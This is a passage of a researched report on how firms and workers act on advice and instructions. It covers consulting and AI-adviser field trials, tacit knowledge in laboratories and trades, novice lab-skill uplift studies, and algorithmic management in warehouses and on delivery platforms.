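Treatment plants increased their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, and control plants by 12. Average use did not change at more than 100 other plants around Mumbai, so the recommendations alone probably had some effect on the control plants. If they would have produced the same 12-point increase in the treatment plants, the four months of help account for about two-thirds of those plants' improvement.

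Output in the treatment firms rose by 9.4 percent compared with the control firms. Productivity, which also accounts for savings in labour and stock, rose by 16.6 percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each plant earned about $325,000 more a year, roughly doubling its profits. The effect would probably have been larger if the control firms had received no advice.

Many directors doubted the recommendations at first, so the consultants often started with the easiest changes to quality and stock control in one part of a factory. When those worked, the directors let them extend the changes and go on to harder ones. The full increase took about a year, even though the consultants knew from the start what they wanted the plants to do.

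### What was left nine years later

The researchers went back in January 2017, about nine years after the trial began, and scored the plants on the same 38 practices.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before the trial | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they had also taken up a few others. Control plants had improved less, and had lost two-thirds of that improvement. In 2017 the two groups' average scores differed by 14 percentage points. After adjusting for each plant's starting score, Bloom and colleagues estimated the remaining effect at about 20 points, almost the same as in 2011.

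The treatment firms also still seemed to be more productive. Each of their workers looked after more looms, and the researchers used this to estimate that output per worker was 35 percent higher than in the control firms. This figure is less reliable than the one from the original trial because the budget for the second visit was too small to collect detailed output records. With only 17 firms, luck could also explain part of any difference.

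When a treatment plant dropped a practice, well over half the time it was because a new plant manager had arrived. The consultants had spent months teaching the previous manager, and the new routines had not had time to become habits that would outlast that manager.

Directors' time was also scarce. Across all the plants, about 29 percent of the abandoned practices were dropped because directors had become busier with something else, such as the family's property or retail business. In about a third of cases, the firm had decided that the practice was not worth the trouble, and some of those decisions may have been correct.

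Some practices lasted much better than others. Plants often stopped displaying written procedures or holding daily meetings about defects. But no plant that adopted preventive maintenance or a system for clearing old stock later dropped it, and the same was true of 14 of the 38 practices. An oracle that knew this could recommend only the practices most likely to last. It could also teach each new manager what the previous one had learned, if the new manager was willing to ask.

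The practices also spread to the treatment firms' other plants, which the consultants had not advised. By 2017 those plants used 47 percent of the practices, about the same as the plants that had been advised. Hardly any practices seem to have spread between firms in the study. A director who sees a practice work in one plant can order it in the next, but has no reason to explain it to a competitor.

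### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Few small businesses can afford a consultant for five months, but an AI system can advise thousands of them cheaply. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of AI advice with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The typical participant was 26 years old and had been running a business, such as a food stall or a poultry farm, for a year.

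The researchers randomly gave 322 of the 640 participants a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4, the same outdated model as in the Procter & Gamble trial. The other 318 received a written business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. Only one of the 640 mentioned the guide when describing recent changes to their business.

The AI adviser usually answered a question with three to five suggestions, and the user could type a number to learn more about one. The average entrepreneur with access received about 24 suggestions. Over the next two months, the researchers asked everyone four times about revenue and profits, and combined the answers into an index of performance.

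Access to the adviser raised the index by an average of 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16), so the trial found no clear average effect. The researchers had also planned to compare entrepreneurs whose performance was above and below the median before the trial. High performers did about 15 percent better with the adviser, while low performers did about 8 percent worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

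Otis and colleagues found that low and high performers asked similar questions, and a computer model could not distinguish the two groups from their messages. Both groups also received similar suggestions, so Otis and colleagues concluded that the difference in performance came from which suggestions people chose and how they carried them out. An early draft had suggested that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems, but the later analysis did not support this.

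Low performers with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to report that they had advertised or offered discounts. These changes can lose money if they don't bring in enough new customers. High performers more often made changes that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and another entrepreneur found a different power source to use during blackouts.

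This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and some of their data fit it poorly. The appendix by Otis and colleagues reports that 55 percent of high performers in the control group used discounts or advertising, compared with 41 percent of low performers, so these choices are not always signs of bad judgement. Low performers may also have cut prices because they could do it without spending anything. One participant in twenty made a profit of about $15 a month or less, which left little money for purchases such as gaming accessories.

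It is also unclear how many participants already used AI. The appendix reports that 38 percent of the control group used ChatGPT at least once a week. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a later article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 percent of participants had never used ChatGPT or anything similar. If the appendix is right, part of the control group could get much the same advice, which would make the adviser's effect look smaller.

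### Startups that studied other firms

The third trial gave every firm AI tools but told only some how other companies had reorganized around AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, worked with 515 startups in a training programme run by the business school INSEAD. They wanted to know whether firms get little from AI because they don't know where to use it.

According to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the study, each startup received about $25,000 in credits and tools and weekly technical training. In a separate hour each week, the 255 treatment firms discussed case studies, including one about a company where a single product manager could release new features without an engineering team. The 260 control firms spent that hour on standard lessons for entrepreneurs, such as how to identify their customers.

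Treatment firms found 44 percent more uses for AI, or about 2.7 more per firm, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that automated a chain of work from compliance checks to pricing bids without hiring technical staff. Its revenue rose from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

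A typical startup in the treatment group probably did not double its revenue, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. For example, suppose 100 startups would each have earned $1,000. If five of them earn $19,000 instead, average revenue is 1.9 times as high, although the other 95 have gained nothing.

Revenue was also only one of several secondary outcomes in the trial, and researchers who measure many outcomes are more likely to find a large effect on one of them by chance. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the trial's registration, lists the main outcomes as the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. Survival could not yet be known when the paper came out in March 2026.

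Treatment firms also planned to raise 39.5 percent less money from investors, while their demand for labour did not change. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that AI lets firms grow with less capital. But one of the case studies described a company that had put off raising venture capital, so some founders may have copied it.

The additional tasks were all internal, such as building the product or designing a web page. Treatment firms did no more customer interviews or investor pitches than control firms. As in the cholera plan, work that depended on outsiders was harder to speed up. The trial also counted finished tasks without measuring their quality, as the commentary *The Mapping Problem* points out. If a founder replaced a specialist with an AI system that made serious mistakes, those mistakes might not have been noticed within ten weeks.

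### Why the results differ

| | Indian weaving firms | Kenyan entrepreneurs | Startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firm | About 270 employees | Very small, one year old | Early stage, aiming for fast growth |
| Treatment group received | Recommendations and four months of help | A GPT-4 adviser | Case studies on reorganizing around AI |
| Control group received | The same kind of recommendations | A written guide | General business lessons |
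| Both groups received | A month of diagnosis | Brief training | AI tools and technical training |
| Main result | 16.6% higher productivity | No clear average effect | 1.9 times the revenue |

Size matters because more people have to cooperate in a larger firm. The Indian firms had four levels of management between the director and the looms, and a new practice could fail at any of them. The owner of a small shop or a startup can often carry out a suggestion the same day. But size cannot explain why the startups gained so much more than the Kenyan businesses, since neither group had much of a hierarchy.

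The owner's skill may explain more. The Kenyan researchers recruited people through a Facebook advertisement, while the startups were in a selective programme and more than half already had customers. However, *The Mapping Problem* reports that startups that had made more progress before the trial did not benefit more from the case studies. Perhaps nearly all the founders were skilled enough to tell which examples suited them.

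The founders also had an easier choice than the Kenyan entrepreneurs, who had to find the useful ideas in a list that included bad ones. The researchers had picked companies that had successfully reorganized around AI, so a founder who copied one was copying something that had worked at least once.

Hands-on help seems to make a large difference even to very small firms. Nordqvist (2026), in *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment*, reports on a randomized trial with 930 entrepreneurs in Uganda. Those who worked with volunteer marketing professionals had monthly sales 51.7 percent higher and profits 35.8 percent higher than the control group. The volunteers helped them improve their products and stand out from competitors, the kind of specific changes that benefited Kenya's high performers. A person who comes to know a business can rule out unsuitable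 ideas before suggesting anything, whereas GPT-4's advice was based only on what the entrepreneur had typed.

Older firms may find it harder to benefit from AI. Lichtenberg (2026) used data on 124,000 small American businesses in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* and found no gain among regular users that were at least eight years old. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a US Census Bureau paper, reports that manufacturers often suffer losses when they first adopt AI. Among older plants, about a third of these losses came from abandoning structured management practices similar to those the consultants had introduced in India. Neither study assigned AI at random, so older firms may differ in other ways, but the results are a reason to doubt that a ministry would respond to case studies as a startup does.

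### Whether execution or advice was the limit

One interpretation of these trials is that firms already get more good advice than they can carry out. The Indian trial supports this, because both groups received recommendations from the same consultants, but plants where a consultant stayed to help adopted about three times as many practices as plants that received only the recommendations.

However, some of the consultants' help was advice. They spent part of the four months persuading directors, deciding which change to try first and correcting procedures that did not suit the plant. An oracle could do much of this from a distance. Someone in the building would still have to notice that a worker had skipped a step, or remind a supervisor to hold the daily meeting. We cannot tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from advice and how much from this on-site help. The researchers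 concluded at the time that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information.

The Kenyan trial gives more support to the view that the advice was not good enough. Suppose that, of an adviser's four suggestions, one would raise profits by 15 percent, one would lower them by 15 percent and two would do nothing. Owners with good judgement choose the first and gain 15 percent, owners with bad judgement choose the second and lose 15 percent, and the average effect may be zero. If a better adviser offered only the best suggestion, everyone who followed it would gain 15 percent without being any better at running a business. Otis and colleagues use a similar mix of suggestions to explain their results.

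A stronger model would probably give better suggestions, but it would also need to know more about each business. The researchers propose giving the AI system an owner's accounts and information about competitors so that it can leave out generic advice. Even then, an owner with no savings could not follow advice that required buying new stock. A good adviser would have to find a cheaper option, and one that works may not always exist.

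The startup trial is the best evidence that information alone can be valuable. The treatment firms had no more money or tools than the control firms, and their demand for labour did not change, yet they got more done. So the control firms must have been able to do more than they did. But startups are unusually easy to reorganize, and nobody in the trial had to change the habits of hundreds of employees.

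Together, these trials suggest that a lack of good advice more often holds firms back when the person who receives it can act alone, and that execution becomes the limit when many people have to make the advice a daily habit. None of the trials involved a difficult physical skill. Researchers have tested such skills separately in laboratories by giving novices help from AI.

Researchers could separate the two limits by varying both in the same trial. They could give some plants a strong AI adviser and others a weak one, and send a human helper to half the plants in each group. If the strong adviser did as well without a helper as with one, better advice could replace on-site help. If both advisers failed without a helper, the owner of an oracle should expect to spend heavily on on-site helpers.

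### Trials with newer models

Few trials have tested whether people act on advice from stronger models. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest did not discuss it. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This is only weak evidence about business advice, because a donation depends mostly on a person's values, and an adviser has few factual mistakes to correct.

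Several field trials are closer to the Kenyan one. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026), Anderson and colleagues give half of the entrepreneurs in a Kampala trial a customized language model in place of a human mentor. If the gains come close to those from the volunteer marketers, hands-on help may matter less than it now appears. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana are testing an AI adviser in Tanzania that people talk to, which could help those who find it hard to type a detailed question.

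In *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025) set out to test a short course in Chile that teaches bookkeeping, marketing and stock control through examples of how to ask an AI system for help. The course could help owners like the low performers in Kenya, if knowing the basics of business makes bad advice easier to recognize. In *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, Cirera and colleagues (2026) are also showing owners how their firms compare with others in the industry, in case they are too confident to look for advice. The researchers plan their final survey for 2027.

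## Hands-on skill in case studies and laboratory trials

A shopkeeper can usually follow advice once they understand it, but someone may know how welding is done and still make a bad weld. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, coined the term "tacit knowledge" and argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell.

One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, following a curve of radius

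r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a beginner who memorized the formula would still fall off. Polanyi saw the same problem in industry. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he described a machine for blowing light bulbs that failed for a whole year to make one flawless bulb in Hungary, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

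If an oracle's plan depends on skills like these, the oracle's owner needs to know how much of each skill good instructions can provide and how long people take to learn the rest.

### Why published articles were not enough to copy a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories tried to copy it. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed their scientists for *The TEA Set* (1974). He found nobody who had built a working laser from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one working. Advice from go-betweens who had never built one was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with help from a successful one.

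One hidden requirement for a working laser was a short wire between two parts. Scientists who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered, but a circuit diagram doesn't show wire length. An oracle might well have worked out the requirement from the physics.

Collins studied only a few laboratories, and those with good contacts may also have had better physicists. Some of the missing knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, because rival scientists withheld details. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins noted that instructions can leave things out because an expert is hiding something, does not realize what a beginner needs to hear, or does not know which of their own habits matter. A superhuman adviser could help in each case by deducing the missing detail or asking the right question.

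Other things are much easier to show than to describe. The 2001 paper is about a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about 20 years to reproduce. A team in Glasgow reproduced it after working alongside a visiting Russian physicist, who greased a thread by drawing it across his skin. He could have written down this technique, but it would have been hard to say how much grease was enough.

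### What happens when skilled people leave

An organization can also lose a skill, as Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American designers told them that documents and computer programs could not replace the judgement people built up by designing and testing weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". They also pointed out that later nuclear programmes took years even with help from earlier ones. Britain needed more than five years, from January 1947 to October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

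Much of that time went on building plants and producing material, so it is a poor measure of missing skill. Designers who wanted money and permission for more tests also had a reason to stress how hard they would be to replace. And the first designers had nobody to learn from, which shows that people can recreate such skills with enough time and resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted this. They used "uninvented" to mean that a later programme would have to redo much of the work, not that it would necessarily fail. Revill and Jefferson (2023), writing about the same issue in biological weapons programmes, argue that communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. A video call, for instance, can show a technique that a letter could not convey.

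The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name of a material in some of its warheads, when it needed more. GAO reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. When staff rebuilt the process, the product was not right. They eventually discovered that it needed an impurity that had been in the original raw material but that modern cleaning removed. The original makers had not known this, so even a retired expert could not have explained it. An oracle might have suggested the impurity sooner, but staff would still have had to make and test new batches.

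### Novices with and without AI

None of these cases involved advice from AI. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest trial of such advice in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have access to the internet alone and 77 to have access to the internet plus the leading AI models of the time.

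Participants received a goal for each of five tasks but no training in techniques, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The main question was how many people would complete all three of the "core" tasks. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The completion rates appear in Hong and colleagues and in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

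| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row represents five people without AI and four with it, and the difference is not significant. But the AI group did somewhat better along the way. By the paper's count, a larger share of that group completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and the group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

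With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but only weak evidence against a smaller one that would still be useful.

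The same few people also tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least four did in one group and at least five in the other. These numbers are tiny, but an organization able to spot such people early might do much better than the averages.

The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters, whose median prediction was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, so knowing how to do the work apparently did not help them judge how hard a beginner would find it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8 and 16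 percent.

### Whether skill or advice was missing

A reanalysis of the trial shows it is only partly true that the AI group knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. The reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for molecular cloning, a task that begins with choosing materials and a method, which can be done entirely on a computer.

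Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve of them (41 percent) completed the task, and nobody else in the group did. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which made most of the failures seem to have happened at the laboratory bench, but many participants had requested several candidates and then used the wrong ones.

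The AI models often gave wrong advice, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested any materials had had a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Even if it is right, 35 of the 60 would still have failed, compared with the 48 who did, so perfect advice about materials and method would have prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

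After the trial, forecasters predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks if it were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts look low if wrong advice caused as many failures as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest.

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), had a more encouraging result. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group's total was four. The paper gives the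 other group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so it is unclear how far participants would have got with AI alone.

The UK AI Security Institute is more confident that AI helps. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult experiment, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Models outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These findings are compatible with the Active Site results, because writing a plan is a different test from carrying it out, and a few of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks.

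### Planning unfamiliar work and doing it

Researchers found a similar gap between planning and execution in office work. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help people do the work of another occupation. They ran the experiment at IG Group, a British trading firm where web analysts write articles about investing. According to Fortune, marketing specialists, who do related work, and technology specialists, who do not, had to outline an article and then write it.

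*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports the grades of the 78 participants. With AI, all three groups scored between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5 for their outlines. For the finished articles, the analysts scored 3.96, the marketing specialists 3.92 and the technology specialists 3.42. AI helped the technology specialists plan about as well as the analysts but not write as well, a limit that Vendraminelli and colleagues call a "wall". This may be because the technology specialists could not tell which parts of a draft needed work.

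AI still sped up execution, cutting writing time from 87 minutes to 22, a larger saving than for outlining. The experiment dates from 2024, and a current model could probably write a better article than the analysts with little help, so the wall in this kind of work has very likely moved.

A larger trial from October 2026 supports this. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 IT apprentices at German vocational schools. AI raised performance on tasks beyond the apprentices' training by 26 to 31 percentage points, and those given AI understood what they had done no worse than those without it.

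People who do better work with AI don't necessarily keep the skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants access to ChatGPT for data science tasks they had not trained for. Those with access did better than those without, though not as well as expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. This might not matter to an oracle's owner if the staff can always consult the oracle.

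All of this work took place on a screen, where a person can paste in the AI's output. A technician using a pipette or a welding torch cannot do that, so the apprentices' gains are weak evidence about manual work.

### What might change the laboratory results

Better demonstrations could help. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Video shows the speed and angle of a movement, which text describes badly. But adding sound and pictures to an AI adviser did not work in early tests at Los Alamos. Volunteers found them distracting, and the AI told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, and an adviser that watched the work through a camera and corrected it in real time might do much better than a recorded video.

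People might also learn to use AI better. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR, suggests many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The way people ask may matter more than how often they ask. The German apprentices who knew more about AI tended to gain more from it.

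Stronger models are the most obvious change, but companies release them faster than researchers can run trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR's author proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Cheaper tests can cover part of the work in the meantime. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of whether AI can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. A novice could use a model that does this well to find out why an experiment failed, but would still have to run the experiment again.

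Machines can replace some of the manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and operate the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with several breakdowns. The person who requests an experiment needs less skill, but the laboratory still depends on the skill of the people who set it up and maintain it.

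### Practice, teachers and years of training

Some skills take only time and practice, while others are very hard to learn without a teacher. In the Active Site trial, 55 percent of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture in eight weeks with no mentor. Experts had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn it from someone else. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, by contrast with the trial result, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship.

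Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, think people often treat several skills as one. They and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, roughly estimate how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Completing a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
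| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The pattern is plausible, though it rests on judgements rather than measurements. Practice works well when learners can see whether an attempt succeeded and can easily try again. A beginner with an independent 20 percent chance of success on each attempt has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But if the beginner keeps making a mistake without noticing it, the tenth attempt may be no better than the first. A teacher can spot the mistake, and an oracle could too if the learner can describe or photograph what happened. The oracle might be especially good at diagnosing unusual failures, which take people the longest to learn. It would help less with mistakes that only an experienced person can detect by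 touch.

Skilled trades require both practice and teaching. An American electrician typically spends four or five years as an apprentice, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. Federal guidelines also recommend at least 144 hours of classroom instruction a year. Over four years, that is 8,000 hours at work and 576 in class, so an oracle that made every class unnecessary would reduce training time by only about 7 percent.

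Superhuman advice could save more time by making the hours at work more useful, for example by helping to choose jobs that teach an apprentice something new. Apprentices spend a lot of time on tasks they already know, partly because employers need the work done, so the 8,000 hours of an electrician's apprenticeship probably overstate how long the skill takes to learn. But licensing rules often require a minimum number of hours, however skilled the apprentice is. Many states also limit how many apprentices each qualified electrician may supervise, so the number of teachers limits how fast the trade can grow, as with military flying instructors. If 1,000 electricians take one apprentice each, there will be at most 2,000 electricians after four years.

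A ministry that needed 10,000 electricians next year would therefore have to recruit them from elsewhere or change the work. American shipyards changed the work during the Second World War. They built ships in sections and turned many of the sections over so that new welders could weld facing downwards, which is much easier to learn than welding overhead.

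## Workers directed by algorithms in practice and in experiments

Warehouses and delivery companies have gone further than the wartime shipyards in changing work to suit new recruits, dividing it into steps so small that a computer can tell each person what to do next. This is part of algorithmic management, in which software assigns, instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Millions of people already work this way, so there is good evidence on how closely they follow the instructions and when they don't.

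### How the software directs people

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research on how employers use algorithms to manage workers. It found that employers direct workers by recommending some options and restricting others, evaluate them by recording what they do and collecting ratings, and discipline them with rewards and the threat of replacement.

A ride-hailing app does nearly all of this. It typically offers a driver one trip rather than a list of passengers to choose from, allows a few seconds to accept, and then shows the route. It raises fares in areas with too few cars to attract drivers there. Passengers rate the driver afterwards, and a driver whose average rating falls too low can lose access to the app.

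Some delivery platforms leave more decisions to the worker. In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) studied 1.2 million orders that 5,292 people shopped for and delivered in New York City. Each worker could see every order in the area. The platform tagged some orders as recommended, based on factors such as the worker's location and past ratings, and sometimes paired two similar orders that a worker had to take together. Workers could ignore the tags and combine as many other orders as they liked.

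In a large warehouse, a handheld scanner shows a "picker" which item to collect next and where it is, and records the time between scans. According to documents that The Verge published in 2019, Amazon's system could issue warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, although supervisors could override it. One warehouse in Baltimore dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. In the trials with Indian health workers, monitoring failed because officials would not impose the penalties. Amazon already controlled its workers' pay, and its software started the disciplinary process without anyone having to choose to do so.

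Amazon can be this strict partly because it can replace people easily. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150 percent a year, so a warehouse with 1,000 workers would have to hire about 1,500 every year. That is feasible when a new picker needs little training, but a ministry would find it much harder to replace its electricians that often.

### How workers get around it

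Workers often figure out the software's rules and exploit them. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were turning off their apps together shortly before planes landed. The apparent shortage of drivers pushed up fares, and they then turned their apps back on. In 2020 Bloomberg found that delivery drivers near Chicago had hung phones in trees close to where Amazon orders were waiting, apparently because the software favoured the nearest phone.

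These drivers gave the software misleading information, as did the crews who exaggerated how badly they needed a truck. A superhuman planner would probably notice a phone that stays in a tree. It would have more trouble with drivers who actually turn off their apps, which they are free to do.

Jiang and Sinchaisri found that new workers relied heavily on a delivery platform's recommendations, while experienced ones increasingly chose other orders. Workers also became faster and more punctual with practice, especially in stores they already knew. An experienced worker may know something the software doesn't, such as which store has a slow checkout. But the platform needs somebody to deliver every order, while a worker paid by the order wants the ones that pay best for the effort. Some of the departures may be agency loss, and the records do not clearly separate these from cases where the worker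 knew better.

Governments have also begun to limit what software may decide. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt rules under which only a human may decide to suspend or close a platform worker's account. An oracle's owner would have to follow such rules too, so a person would have to make decisions that Amazon had largely automated.

### Packers and pickers at Alibaba

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba uses an algorithm to tell its packers which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages.

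Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the packer had a better solution because they had information the algorithm lacked. A packer might see, for example, that an item is bulkier than the database indicates. In other cases the packer was unable or unwilling to follow an instruction exactly because it was too complex. Fitting ten objects into the smallest possible box can be difficult, and taking a larger box is easier. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

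The researchers then built an algorithm that used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large randomized trial, the share of these targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time for them fell by 4.5 percent. These gains apply only to the targeted packages, and workers were already packing most packages as instructed.

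A simple calculation shows why an instruction that is worse on paper can be better in practice. Suppose a smaller box saves c if the packer manages to use it, and a failed attempt wastes t of the packer's time. If the packer succeeds with probability q, the smaller box is worth prescribing only if

q × c > (1 − q) × t

If the smaller box saves 3 cents and a failed attempt costs 7 cents, prescribing the smaller box saves money on average only when q, the chance that the worker packs it as instructed, is above 70 percent. An algorithm that assumed workers always obey would prescribe the smaller box every time. An oracle could make the same mistake if its owner asked for the best plan without saying who would carry it out.

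Workers may also care where an instruction comes from. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, at another Alibaba warehouse where pickers earned an hourly wage. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the experiment. The researchers followed 50 pickers for 15 days in 2019 as they completed nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each. Half of the pickers received their lists from a person, while the other half scanned a bar code and got their lists from a machine. In both groups, an algorithm had assigned the lists using the same rule.

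The pickers who believed an algorithm had chosen their lists worked 15.6 to 17.9 percent more efficiently. They also rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, and the gains were largest among those who cared most about fairness at work. Perhaps pickers suspected a human distributor of saving the easy lists for friends. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers had similar results.

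Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and fifteen days is too short to show whether it would last for years. But the result is encouraging for an oracle's owner, because productivity rose without a better plan. If people trust a machine to be impartial, they may accept unpopular tasks from it that they would resent from a supervisor. The effect may be weaker in jobs where people want a boss to recognize their individual strengths.

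### Legal cases in Peru

The pickers' lists were much alike, so it hardly mattered who got which. Matching people to tasks matters more in legal work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomized trial at OEFA, the Peruvian agency that enforces environmental law. Its legal analysts bring charges against companies, assess their replies and draft the final decisions. A case normally expires if the agency hasn't decided it within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, although the agency can get an extension of up to three months.

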